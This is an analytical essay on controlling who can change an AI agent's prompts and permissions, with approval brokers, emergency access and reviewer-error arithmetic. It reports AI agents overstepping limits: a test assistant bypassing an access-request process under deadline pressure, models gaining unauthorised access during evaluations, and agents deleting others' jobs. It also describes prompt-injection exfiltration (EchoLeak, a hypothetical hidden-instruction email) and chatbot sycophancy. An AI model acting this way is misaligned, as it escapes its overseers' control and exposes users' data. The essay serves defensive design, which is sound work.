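According to Anthropic, Claude Code enforces permission rules itself, so an edit to a CLAUDE.md file can't change them. The settings file does contain permission rules, and Claude Code reloads it during a session, so an agent that managed to rewrite it might gain new permissions within the same task. An administrator can prevent this with a central setting that makes Claude Code ignore permission rules in user and project files. Developers with administrator rights on their machines can still edit a central settings file stored there, so companies can use device-management software to restore the approved copy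 on a schedule.

Agents sometimes bypass an approval process without any hostile instruction. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, product manager Vivek Vuppala describes his team's test of a company assistant that could file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the required request and within seconds tried to grant the access directly. This is a single anecdote about dashboard access, with no figures on how often it happened. But a coding agent with write access to the refund agent's settings would have the same opportunity, and a user could easily make a similar remark to it, such as "the payments approver is on holiday and the sale starts tomorrow".

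Vuppala's remedy is to keep the credential for changing access away from the agent. A separate service holds it and takes the details of each change from the approved record instead of from the agent's messages. If the agent tries to change access directly, the application refuses, whether a deadline, a misleading document or the agent's own reasoning prompted the attempt.

This separation fails if the agent can approve its own request. An agent that operates an employee's browser may be able to press any button the employee can, and the log would show the employee's name beside the approval. For higher-risk requests, Vuppala therefore wants the approval to require something the agent cannot produce, such as a passkey tap or a biometric check that confirms a live person is present. A passkey is a secret key held on a phone or hardware device, which typically responds only after its owner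 unlocks or touches it. The approver should also see the diff on a device that the agent doesn't control. Otherwise, the agent could show the approver a harmless change and submit a different one for approval.

Low-risk changes have no human approver, so a tap cannot protect them. An agent could propose dozens of them to its own prompt and end up with instructions that no person had read. The simplest answer is to send a person every change an agent proposes to its own configuration, however small.

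### Changing the approval rules

The shop already requires two approvers for changes to the broker's policy and catalogue. The broker must also check rule changes against the rules already in force. Otherwise, a single request could remove the requirement for the payments team's approval and raise the refund limit, and the broker would approve the new limit under the new rule.

The automated tests need the same protection. A minor prompt edit that passes them goes live without human review, so deleting a test changes the approval rules in practice.

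A team should have to agree to any change that removes its own say. If marketing wants to stop sending seasonal offers to legal, legal should be one of the two approvers. This gives each team a veto over simplifying the process, so the shop would need a named executive to settle disagreements.

A system can make it easier to tighten a rule than to loosen it. Claude Code has an optional mode that merges settings from all centrally managed sources. For settings that act as locks, it applies the strictest value from any source and accepts a looser one only from the highest-ranked source. But it also combines lists of allowed actions, so a lower-ranked source can widen what the agent may do. Anthropic advises using this mode only if administrators control every source below the highest. In the shop, a team could add an approver for its own settings with one colleague's agreement, but would need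 the full process to remove one.

The people who administer the broker's servers and its signing key could change the rules without going through the approvals, so the shop should have very few of them, require two to act together, and send the logs to a system that none of them administers. Claude Code's central settings have less protection. Any Owner can edit them for the whole organisation, and Anthropic describes no second approver. The audit log records who made each change, which device they used, and references to the old and new values, so a colleague could discover a bad edit afterwards.

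### Emergency access

Some changes cannot wait for two approvers. Emergency access, or break-glass access, is a recorded exception that allows an urgent change before normal approval. Suppose the shop's warehouse floods on a Saturday morning, when few support staff are working, and the shop has to cancel several hundred orders worth between £250 and £400 each. The agent can refund only £250. As before, the figures are invented.

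| Time | Event | Limit |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Saturday 10:00 | The payments manager on call requests emergency access, gives a reason and taps a security key. The broker issues a 30-minute grant for the refund limit alone and immediately alerts the payments and platform teams | £250 |
| Saturday 10:10 | The manager commits the change, and the broker marks the new version as unratified | £400 |
| Saturday 10:30 | The grant expires | £400 |
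| Sunday 10:10 | The change stays if another payments employee and a platform engineer have ratified it. If not, the broker reverses it | £400 or £250 |

The exception needs both a 30-minute limit on how long the manager can edit and a 24-hour limit on how long an unreviewed edit can affect customers. Without the 24-hour limit, the £400 figure could stay in place for months after everyone had forgotten the flood.

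To reverse the change, the broker should remove only the emergency edit, because restoring Saturday's earlier version would also undo any ordinary changes people had approved since. Reversal doesn't recover money the agent has already paid, so the alert has to reach someone who can act on a Saturday, and the person who used the access must not be able to silence it.

Automatic reversal can be dangerous when the emergency change reduced the agent's powers. If the manager had cut the limit to £50 to stop a fraud, and it went back to £250 on Sunday because nobody had answered a message, the fraud could resume. Reductions should stay in force until somebody decides to lift them.

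The shop can prepare for the most serious cases by approving and signing in advance a safe configuration in which the agent makes no payments and passes every request to staff. Anyone on call could then switch to it without a new approval. The shop also needs a way to act when the broker is down, such as a sealed administrator's password that two people can open together. Using the password would set off the drift alarm, which is useful here as a second alert. The shop should change the password afterwards.

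The broker already sends requests to a backup approver when the first is absent, so an absence alone is not an emergency. The shop should also reserve emergency access for people, because an absent owner and a deadline were enough for the test assistant to skip the normal process.

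## What the control prevents when many teams change one agent

Running an access broker costs money and slows people down, so a company needs a good reason to replace the permanent editing rights its teams already have. The argument for doing so has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Many people can change the agent.
2. Most of them rarely do.
3. Somebody could steal or misuse any of their accounts.
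4. One edit reaches everyone who uses the agent.
5. Therefore, removing standing access reduces the risk of a harmful edit.

### How well the premises hold

The refund agent's 45 editors are an assumption made for the example. There seem to be no published figures for how many employees can edit a typical company's agents, so each company has to count its own editors. The count should include database administrators and anyone else who can change a setting without opening the agent's settings page.

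Least privilege for each task has been the ideal since a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), but companies settled for broader roles because nobody could reset a person's permissions for every task. A role has to cover the most demanding job that any of its holders might do, so on most days most holders have more access than they need. If only three engineers can edit an agent, just-in-time authorisation offers much less benefit, and ordinary code review might work nearly as well.

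A log of edits shows how often people use their access. If the shop makes 20 edits a month, at least 25 of its 45 editors make none that month. Evidence from other companies also suggests that access often goes unused, but it is less precise. *One stolen credential is all it takes to compromise everything* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Unit 42, the incident-response team at Palo Alto Networks, analysed more than 680,000 cloud identities and found that 99% had excessive permissions. The excess included access that had gone unused for at least 60 days. The 99% is a share of identities, not of permissions, and it covers cloud accounts in general rather than the right to edit agents.

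Account theft is common, though it is no longer the most common way into a company's systems. The 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly analysis of security incidents attributes 13% of them to credential abuse and 31% to software flaws, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Stolen credentials ranked first in all earlier editions, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Unit 42's figures for how attackers got in include 13% for previously stolen credentials and 8% for insiders, according to ITPro's *Vast majority of breaches enabled by preventable gaps, identity weaknesses*. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) also states that identity weaknesses played a material role in almost 90% of the company's investigations. That is a much broader category, and the company sells security products.

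A small risk for each account adds up across 45 of them. If each account independently has a 1% chance of being taken over in a year, the chance that a thief takes over at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁵, or about 36%. With three accounts, it would be about 3%. The 1% is invented, but the total risk grows with the number of accounts whatever the true figure is.

The fourth premise holds for any agent with one shared prompt. Codewall, a security company, tested Lilli, an internal AI platform that more than 43,000 McKinsey employees use. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* reports that Codewall's attacking program gained write access to the database that held Lilli's system prompts and that, according to Codewall, a single command could have rewritten them. The program got in through a software flaw without using anyone's login, so removing employees' editing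 rights would not have kept it out.

A company can limit how many people an edit reaches at first. After the complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts for changes that might make the model less capable. If the shop tried a new prompt on 5% of conversations for a day, a mistake that every approver missed would affect about a twentieth as many customers that day.

The conclusion holds only if the control doesn't create equal risks. An intruder could attack the service that now holds the write access, and slow approvals could prolong an incident. OpenAI needed a fast prompt edit in April 2025, after a GPT-4o update made ChatGPT too eager to please its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the problem, and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.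 If that edit had needed approval from someone who was asleep, users would have had the faulty version for longer. With emergency access and a well-guarded deployment service, the conclusion is reasonable for an agent with many editors, though nobody appears to have measured how much the control reduces the risk.

### From 32,400 person-hours to 20

A simple sum compares how long people can edit the agent under the two arrangements. A 30-day month has 720 hours, and the shop is assumed to issue 20 one-hour grants in that time:

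```
standing access:   45 people × 720 hours = 32,400 person-hours a month
one-hour grants:   20 grants × 1 hour    =     20 person-hours a month
```

The second total is 1,620 times smaller. Someone who broke into a random editor's account at a random moment would have about a 0.06% chance of finding an open editing right, compared with 100% under standing access.

A thief who can wait is much more likely to find an open grant. With 20 grants a month among 45 people, each editor receives one roughly every ten weeks. If grants arrive at random, a thief who goes undetected in one account has about a 10% chance of seeing a grant open within a week and about a 36% chance within a month. One-hour grants therefore reduce the risk from a patient thief by a factor of three to ten, which is useful but much less than 1,620. Approving an exact diff gives better protection, because a thief who finds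 an open grant can commit only the text that the approvers have already read.

The thief can also file a request instead of waiting for one. All 45 accounts can file requests at any hour, so that right could still be misused during 32,400 person-hours a month. Whether a request succeeds depends on the tests and the approvers, which this calculation does not include.

The number of honest mistakes hardly depends on these hours, because the shop still makes 20 edits a month. If one edit in 20 contains a serious mistake, the shop can expect one such mistake a month under either arrangement, unless a test or an approver catches it. An approver can accept a bad edit, which then goes live with a complete and valid record.

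The sum also leaves out the deployment service, which has write access for all 720 hours. It measures only how long somebody could make a bad edit, not how long a bad edit affects customers. In guidance reported by Help Net Security, security specialists from AWS and SANS use "attack surface minutes" for the time a weakness stays exploitable before controls contain it. An equivalent for prompts would be the time between a bad edit's release and its reversal, which was four days for Claude Code's length limit. Monitoring and quick reversal reduce that time, but shorter grants don't.

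### Mistakes, insiders, thieves and accidents

How much the control helps depends on the source of the harm. The table assumes the shop's full arrangement, in which nobody can write directly to the live configuration and each approval covers one exact diff.

| Source of harm | Prevents | Delays | Only records |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Well-meant edit | A significant change that only its author has seen | A mistake that the approvers also miss | A small wording change with an unexpected effect |
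| Malicious insider | A significant change made alone | A change with a false reason or a willing accomplice | A harmful change that qualifies for automatic approval |
| Stolen account | A significant change made as soon as the thief logs in | A plausible request in the employee's name | A harmful change that qualifies for automatic approval |
| Accidental weakening of safeguards | Removal of a listed safeguard without its owner's agreement | A removal that its owner wrongly thinks is safe | A harmless-looking line that exposes something outside the diff |

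An approver would have had good reason to accept Anthropic's length limit for Claude Code, a mistake that had passed weeks of tests. A record of each change still helps in such a case. Anthropic was dealing with three separate changes that affected different users on different schedules, and together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. If a company logs the configuration version with each session, it can compare sessions before and after each change. Anthropic has since built tools to make prompt changes easier to review and audit.

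Well-meant changes to things other than prompts can also do serious damage. A Meta employee followed flawed advice from an AI agent and exposed large amounts of data to unauthorised engineers for more than two hours, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta confirmed the incident but said nobody had mishandled user data. The employee was not editing an agent, and it isn't clear whether a second person reviewed the change, so the case shows only that well-meant changes still need checking.

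The requirement for a second person is the main protection against an insider. A time limit alone would do little, because a dishonest employee who is eligible for an hour of editing can request it and misuse it. Under the shop's rules, the employee also has to write down a false reason, put their name to the diff and get it approved by someone from another team, which would presumably deter some people. Administrators of the broker can bypass all these steps, so they need separate controls.

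The time limit matters more against a thief, because a stolen login no longer gives immediate control of the agent. On criminal markets, access to a company account without special privileges costs about $700 and administrator access about $1,300, according to SpyCloud's *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report*. SpyCloud, a security vendor, attributes the difference to the work an administrator account saves the buyer. An account that can only request changes to an agent should likewise be worth less to a thief than one that can make them, though no market figures exist for that comparison.

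Someone who steals an account can still impersonate its owner. If the payments approver replies to a request with "Are you sure about £500?", the thief can answer from the same account. For high-risk changes, the approver should confirm the request another way, such as by phone, or the broker should require a passkey from the requester.

Accidents are the hardest of the four to see in a diff. NordLayer, a security company, uncovered a case in which a project's instructions directed a coding assistant to an access token in a settings file that also held production passwords. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks and sent its contents to an outside AI service each time, according to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak*. The instruction would have looked sensible to an approver, who would have needed to open the settings file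 to discover the problem.

An employee can also weaken an agent's safeguards without editing anything, by starting a second copy with less protection. Anthropic is working to prevent its employees from doing this by accident. In July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. The models were deliberately running without their usual cyber safeguards, and an outside evaluator's test environment had internet access by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes new monitoring and a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment. The company was also building controls to stop employees from "accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations" than these.

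Anthropic described that plan in one sentence and did not explain how the controls would work. They could refuse weaker settings to everybody, or allow them for a stated purpose and a limited time, which would be just-in-time authorisation. Either approach would have to operate where employees start agents, because a broker that only checks edits to the shared configuration would never receive a request. The plan would not have prevented the July incidents, because the evaluators had turned the safeguards off on purpose and the fault was in the test environment.

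In the same post, Anthropic describes a more familiar use of the idea. As part of a security programme that began in April, it reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. It gave no figures and did not mention the right to edit agents' prompts.

### What happened to Grok in 2025

The best-documented unauthorised prompt edits come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok answers questions publicly on the social network X. Four changes in 2025 are relevant, and just-in-time authorisation would have handled them quite differently.

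In February 2025, an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI let users read the prompt, and some found the line and complained. The company then removed it. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that the employee had thought the change would help and had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

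Requiring a colleague to approve the exact diff would probably have prevented this edit. The instruction was short, and outsiders objected as soon as they read it, so a colleague would probably have objected too. Temporary access alone might well have failed, because a manager could easily have given a well-meaning engineer an hour to improve the prompt. Babuschkin argued that the system had worked as it should, since users could see the prompt and xAI acted on their complaints. Publishing the prompt did help people find the mistake, but only after it had gone live.

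The May edit was more serious because xAI already had a review process. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI called the change unauthorised and said that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident." It promised to add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, publish its prompts, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. xAI also reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

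Adding another approval step to that process would not have helped if the same way around it had stayed open. Removing standing write access might have, provided that the person had used an ordinary editing right and that the enforcement points covered every place where they could write. If the person administered the system that stored the prompt, they might have got around a broker as well. xAI did not say who made the edit, exactly what they changed or how they avoided the review, so a firmer judgement isn't possible. (Grok itself blamed a "rogue employee" in reply to a user, but a chatbot's joke about its maker is not evidence.)

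Two months later, after Grok posted a new round of offensive replies, members of the US Congress wrote to xAI to ask which checks it had put in place since May. Senator Hickenlooper's office published the letter, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

xAI had made two changes at about that time. One was to Grok's published instructions. The new version directed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*. Nothing in that account suggests that anyone made this change without permission. If it was company policy, the approvers would presumably have approved it, and the broker would only have recorded their names. Just-in-time authorisation enforces an organisation's decisions about its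 agent, including decisions that outsiders think are bad.

The other change was an update to code that prepared Grok's input. xAI made it at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, and it unexpectedly added a set of old instructions to the prompt. Grok posted praise for Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without provocation. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched Grok off on X, according to the company's apology in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI tested the instructions in different combinations and traced the behaviour to three of them. One described Grok as unafraid to offend "people who are politically correct", and another was an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

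Protecting only the prompt file would not have prevented this, because nobody needed to edit that file. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the text xAI blamed does not appear in the history of its published prompts. xAI updated the published copies by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live.

A broker could have helped if it had covered the program as well as the prompt and compared the full text the model receives before and after the update. The diff would then have shown the old instructions, which xAI had not meant to add. A check of the assembled prompt at each run could also have stopped the altered version before Grok used it. Tests might have caught the change too. In a statement copied on the website *groks instructies*, xAI says it normally tests a new model with Grok's prompt and tools before release, but it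 does not say whether this code update went through the same tests. It has since added further monitoring and pre-release checks.

All these explanations come from xAI, and outsiders cannot confirm them. The effects of the two changes in the July case are especially hard to separate because both encouraged similar behaviour. In its statement, xAI blames the old instructions and does not discuss whether the newly published ones made the replies worse.

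### When harmless edits combine

Several approved edits can produce an agent that nobody would have approved as a whole. Suppose the shop also has a staff assistant, which answers employees' questions from the company handbook and replies only to them. Three teams improve it over the spring:

| Edit | Reads text from outsiders | Reads account records | Sends email outside |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Before any edit | No | No | No |
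| March: support adds the shared inbox, to summarise complaints | Yes | No | No |
| April: payments adds account records, to answer staff questions | Yes | Yes | No |
| May: marketing adds outgoing email, to send newsletters | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In June, a stranger sends the support inbox a complaint with hidden instructions to look up a named customer and email that customer's details to another address. An employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's complaints. The assistant's permissions allow it to read the message, look up the customer and send the email, so it will leak the details if it obeys the hidden instructions.

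Each edit was reasonable when its team made it. Support approved reading complaints, payments approved showing records to staff, and marketing approved sending newsletters, but nobody approved letting a stranger retrieve a customer's records. That became possible only when the assistant had all three permissions, whichever team made the last edit. After April, a planted instruction could make the assistant look up a record, but only an employee would see the result. Without the inbox, the assistant could have read records and sent email, but strangers could not have given it instructions.

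Researchers demonstrated an attack of this kind, called EchoLeak, against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot extract files from a company's storage and send them out through trusted Microsoft addresses, without the victim clicking on anything. Okta, which sells identity software, points out that Copilot had permission for each action. Microsoft fixed the flaw in June 2025, before attackers had used it widely. Copilot's combination of permissions came from the product's design, but separate edits by different teams can give an agent the same combination.

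Just-in-time authorisation alone does not solve this. All three teams could have used one-hour grants or had an exact diff approved, and every approval would have been valid. The check for conflicting edits to one version would not have helped either, because the edits were a month apart and each started from the live configuration.

Prompt edits also combine, and their joint effect is harder to work out. Anthropic found that its length limit for Claude Code hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". OpenAI's GPT-4o update combined several improvements in how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model too eager to please. These were changes to training, so they are only an analogy for prompt edits. OpenAI tested the combined model before release, and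 most results looked good, but none of the tests specifically measured flattery. Testing the combined changes is therefore necessary, but it can miss a problem that no test was designed to measure.

### One owner and a check on the whole configuration

The shop's catalogue lists an owner for each setting, which shows who understands a refund limit, but nobody is responsible for the agent as a whole. The catalogue should also list one person who is responsible for everything the agent can do, and a deputy to cover absences. That person doesn't need to approve minor wording changes, but they should approve any change that gives the agent a new information source, tool or recipient. They should also decide what the agent must never be able to do.

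The broker can then enforce that decision on the configuration that would result from each request, as well as reviewing the diff:

```
apply the diff to a copy of the live configuration
include inherited settings and any agents that this one can message
if a single session could then
        read text that outsiders can write, and
        read private data, and
        send information outside the shop:
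    refuse the request and notify the agent's owner
```

Software suits this check because the number of tool combinations grows quickly. An agent with ten tools has 45 possible pairs and 120 possible groups of three, far more than an approver could consider for each request. The rule in this example is simpler, since the software needs only three labels for each tool: whether it reads content that outsiders can write, whether it reveals private data, and whether it can send information out.

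Labelling tools correctly takes some care. A tool that opens web pages can also send information out, because an agent can put private data into the address it requests, so a read-only label would be wrong. A shared calendar contains text from outsiders if anyone can send an invitation. Anyone who can change a tool's labels can switch off the check for that tool, so the labels need the same protection as the policy.

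In May, the broker would have refused marketing's edit and notified the staff assistant's owner. The newsletters aren't necessarily the feature to give up just because marketing asked last. The owner could limit outgoing email to a fixed newsletter template that contains no text from the agent, or move the complaint summaries to a separate assistant without access to account records. Guidance from AWS and SANS favours this kind of separation. However, if the separate assistants can pass messages to each other freely, the route opens again.

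The owner could also keep all three features in one configuration but prevent any one session from combining all three, as Silverlock's design does for the accounting agent. For example, the staff assistant could lose access to account records once it read the inbox, so an employee would have to start a new session to ask about a payment.

The check is less useful for wording, so for prompt edits the broker should run the full set of tests on the combined prompt, including inherited instructions. The owner should also read the whole prompt from time to time, since six teams can easily leave it with an inconsistent tone and contradictory rules about refunds. The owner or any other approver may still miss the contradictions.

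Before switching on the check, the shop would have to review its existing agents and fix any that failed. If it switched the check on in June, after marketing's edit, the staff assistant would already break the rule, and the broker would refuse every later request to change it, even one to correct a spelling mistake.

Anthropic did something similar on a larger scale with its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns from rewards. By spring 2026 it was producing new environments faster than it could check them, and it had found faults caused by an accumulation of messy code. In April it froze all changes to the environments in production for about a month. During the freeze, owners tested and repaired their own environments, and each repaired environment had to pass a rebuilt review before Anthropic used it in training again. The company flagged more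 than 10% of the environments in use for problems including broken tasks and wrong settings. A training system is very different from an agent's configuration, but a shop whose teams had been adding tools for years might also find faults that nobody noticed when each tool was added.

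## Whether approvers can judge the changes

A second person's approval prevents a harmful edit only if that person can recognise that it is harmful. Permission changes are usually easier to judge than prompt changes. With some settings, the approver may never see the most important effect.

### A permission diff and a prompt diff

Suppose the payments team at the invented shop wants the refund agent to help people who live together but order from separate accounts. It proposes this change:

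```
payments permission: whose orders and payments the agent can read

-   the customer in the conversation
+   the customer in the conversation, and any customer
+   with the same delivery address
```

An approver can work out exactly what this change makes possible, and the shop can count the people it affects. If 30,000 of the shop's 200,000 customers share an address with another customer, the agent could read those 30,000 people's orders during somebody else's conversation. The diff doesn't show how often the agent would reveal anything, but the approver can object without knowing that. For example, if a customer's former partner has moved out but still has the old address on their account, the customer could ask the agent what the partner has been buying.

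The support team wants the agent to answer simple questions about orders, so it proposes a change to the prompt:

```
system prompt

-   pass every other request to the support team.
+   pass every other request to the support team,
+   unless you can resolve it yourself.
```

The new wording sounds sensible, and the agent's permissions stay the same. But the model might refund a very old order to resolve a complaint, and the payments service would allow the refund. It might also keep talking to an angry customer who needs a person. An approver can imagine these outcomes but can't tell from the wording whether they would happen, or how often.

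Test results would give the approver something firmer. The shop could run 40 staged conversations of each kind with the live prompt and 40 with the proposed one. These results are invented:

| Staged request | Agent with the live prompt | Agent with the proposed prompt |
| :- | :- | :- |
| When did you dispatch my order? | Passed it to support 40 times | Answered 37 times, passed it on 3 times |
| £80 refund on an order from last week | Paid 40 times | Paid 40 times |
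| £80 refund on an order from last year | Passed it to support 40 times | Passed it on 34 times, paid 6 times |
| Angry customer asks for a manager | Passed it to support 40 times | Passed it on 25 times, kept talking 15 times |

The agent now answers questions about dispatch, as support wanted, but it also refunds year-old orders and keeps handling customers who have asked for a manager. Support could propose a narrower sentence, such as "answer questions about dispatch dates from the order record", and rerun the tests.

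If support had chosen all the tests, it might have tried only questions about dispatch. Each team should therefore write tests for the conditions it owns, so payments would write the test with the year-old order.

Rare mistakes take many more runs to detect. If the new prompt made the agent wrongly refund one old order in 100, 40 staged conversations would have about a 33% chance of revealing the problem, and 300 would have about a 95% chance. An approver can therefore conclude little from a result of "no failures" without knowing how many times the test ran.

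The request should also explain who the change affects and how to reverse it. Staff could restore the old sentence in the prompt within minutes, but the shop might not recover the refunds. They could revoke the agent's wider access to orders just as quickly, but a customer would still know what the agent had revealed. A gradual rollout is most useful when reversing the change can't undo the harm.

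Clinton's team at Anthropic asks four questions about any proposed use of an agent, and an approver could compare the answers before and after a permission change:

- What content does it read that an attacker could have written?
- What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?
- How much damage could it do if it went wrong?
- Could staff see what it had done, and tell its actions from a user's?

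The shared-address change extends the possible damage from one customer's records to a household's. For the last question, the approver should ask whether the log shows whose orders the agent read. Without that detail, the shop could not notice a disclosure to a former partner or investigate it properly afterwards.

### One flag with two effects

A single setting can remove a safeguard and the record that would reveal its absence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, describes one such setting. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that check exchanges with its models and block help with making biological weapons. From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers blocked nothing on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133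 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

The cause was an on-off flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off the blocking and stopped the system from recording suspicious exchanges or sending them for review, so anyone watching for alerts would have seen none. Anthropic discovered the problem after publishing its previous risk report in February, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026).

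The case didn't involve an agent's prompt, and The Next Web's account doesn't mention who applied the flag to the contractors' traffic or whether anybody approved it. It is therefore no evidence of an approver making a mistake, but it shows how little an approver might have learned from a diff. If the request had read "internal use: off → on", an approver might have expected fewer interruptions for staff who test the models. The flag's name described its purpose, and the approver might not have known that code elsewhere made the same flag control logging.

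A list of the people affected might have exposed the problem, because an approver who saw "50,000 contractors" beside "internal use" would have had reason to ask whether the use was really internal. The Next Web reports that outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and that many of those vendors had screening too weak to stop attackers, even less capable ones.

Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could search them afterwards. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to make the models misbehave. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it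 also concluded that other undiscovered problems of this kind were now more likely.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) agrees with that worry and points out how long such mistakes tend to last. The same document describes a case much closer to an agent's configuration. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting other agents on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the new agents ran without permission checks or monitoring. Anthropic noticed only because the agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident.

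In both cases, testing the running system would have been more informative than reading a description of the setting. After each change, the shop's broker could ask a test copy of the agent for a £5,000 refund, then check that the payments service refused it and that the refusal appeared in the log. The broker should repeat the test every day, because a safeguard can stop working even if nobody edits the agent. thezvi describes filters on Anthropic's training data that were misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing.

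### Tired approvers

Even good evidence is useless if the approver no longer reads it. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions, and tried five commercial agents. Citing earlier studies of permissions, they warn that people overwhelmed by prompts often grant too much. The commercial agents tended either to interrupt the user constantly or to rely on an AI reviewer that the user could barely see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve any in advance.

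WorkOS's *Agent Night recap* (2026) describes how users tend to approve a coding agent's commands one by one until they get tired of it, then turn on the option that skips permission checks altogether. WorkOS, a login and access-control software company, sells an alternative and gives no figures, but the account is consistent with Michael and Roesner's warning.

Both are about approving an agent's actions, but approving changes to its configuration puts less pressure on the approver. A coding agent may ask for approval many times an hour, and the person answering wants the task finished. The invented shop makes about 20 edits a month, some of which need no human approval, and the approver usually comes from another team. Fatigue would be a bigger danger at a company with hundreds of agents, or for a platform engineer who has to approve half the requests.

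No study appears to have measured how accurately approvers judge changes to an agent's configuration. Research on code review could stand in for research on prompt changes, because code reviewers also read a diff and predict its effects. But code usually behaves more consistently than a prompt, so success rates from code review would probably overstate how well approvers judge prompt changes. Access reviews, in which managers periodically confirm which rights their staff should keep, are more relevant to permission changes. However, a manager working through a long list of existing rights has less reason to examine each one than somebody deciding on a single new request, so access reviews could understate how well approvers judge permission changes.

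### What happens to 500 changes

An illustrative sum shows what imperfect approval would achieve. All the rates are assumptions. Suppose teams propose 500 changes, which would take the shop about two years, and 2% of them are harmful. Reviewers catch 70% of the harmful ones and wrongly refuse 5% of the good ones:

```
500 changes, 2% harmful:         10 harmful, 490 good
reviewers catch 70% of the 10:   7 refused, 3 go live
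reviewers refuse 5% of the 490:  about 25 good changes refused
```

Fatigue could change these figures in either direction. Some tired reviewers approve almost everything, while others refuse anything they don't immediately understand.

| Reviewers | Harmful changes they catch | Good changes they refuse | Harmful changes that go live | Good changes lost |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Careful | 70% | 5% | 3 | About 25 |
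| Tired and lenient | 30% | 1% | 7 | About 5 |
| Tired and suspicious | 70% | 15% | 3 | About 74 |
| Approving everything | 0% | 0% | 10 | 0 |

Even the careful reviewers would look unreasonable to the teams. They refuse about 32 changes, of which only seven are harmful, so more than three-quarters of their refusals are mistakes. Good changes are so much more common than harmful ones that refusing even a small share of them by mistake leads to more wrong refusals than right ones.

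The share of requests that reviewers approve is also a poor measure of their care. The careful reviewers approve about 94%, the lenient ones about 98%, and those who approve everything 100%. A high approval rate for a coding agent's permission requests would be just as ambiguous, since most of the actions may be harmless. The share of correct decisions is a poor measure too, because those who approve everything are right 98% of the time and the careful reviewers only about 94.5%.

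A better check would be for the agent's owner to occasionally submit a harmful request, with the broker set never to apply it, and see whether the approvers object. Ten such requests would give only a rough estimate of how often approvers catch harmful changes, but would show whether they were reading the requests at all.

The careful reviewers wrongly refuse three or four good changes for each harmful one they stop. That is worthwhile if the harmful change would have disclosed customers' orders, but not if it would only have made a greeting sound awkward. The result also depends on how common harmful changes are. If one change in 20 were harmful, careful reviewers would let through seven or eight harmful changes among the 500.

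### Giving approvers less to read and more to go on

The usual remedy for fatigue is to send people fewer requests, and risk tiers do this. Suppose 350 of the 500 changes go through automatically, including one harmful change that the tests miss. People then review 150 changes, nine of them harmful. At the same error rates, they wrongly refuse about seven good changes instead of 25, but between three and four harmful changes go live instead of three. For the tiers to bring that number below three, the lighter workload would have to help reviewers catch more than 78% of the harmful changes they see. Even without that improvement, fewer harmful changes go live than with the tired and lenient reviewers, who let seven through.

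Adding a second approver to every request helps less than it seems to. If two careful reviewers made independent mistakes and either could refuse a change, only about one harmful change would go live, but they would wrongly refuse about 48 good ones. Reviewers who read the same diff are also unlikely to make independent mistakes. For example, no number of reviewers could tell from "internal use: on" alone that the flag controlled logging. Giving each approver different evidence is more useful, so that the payments team checks the refund tests while the legal team reads the wording.

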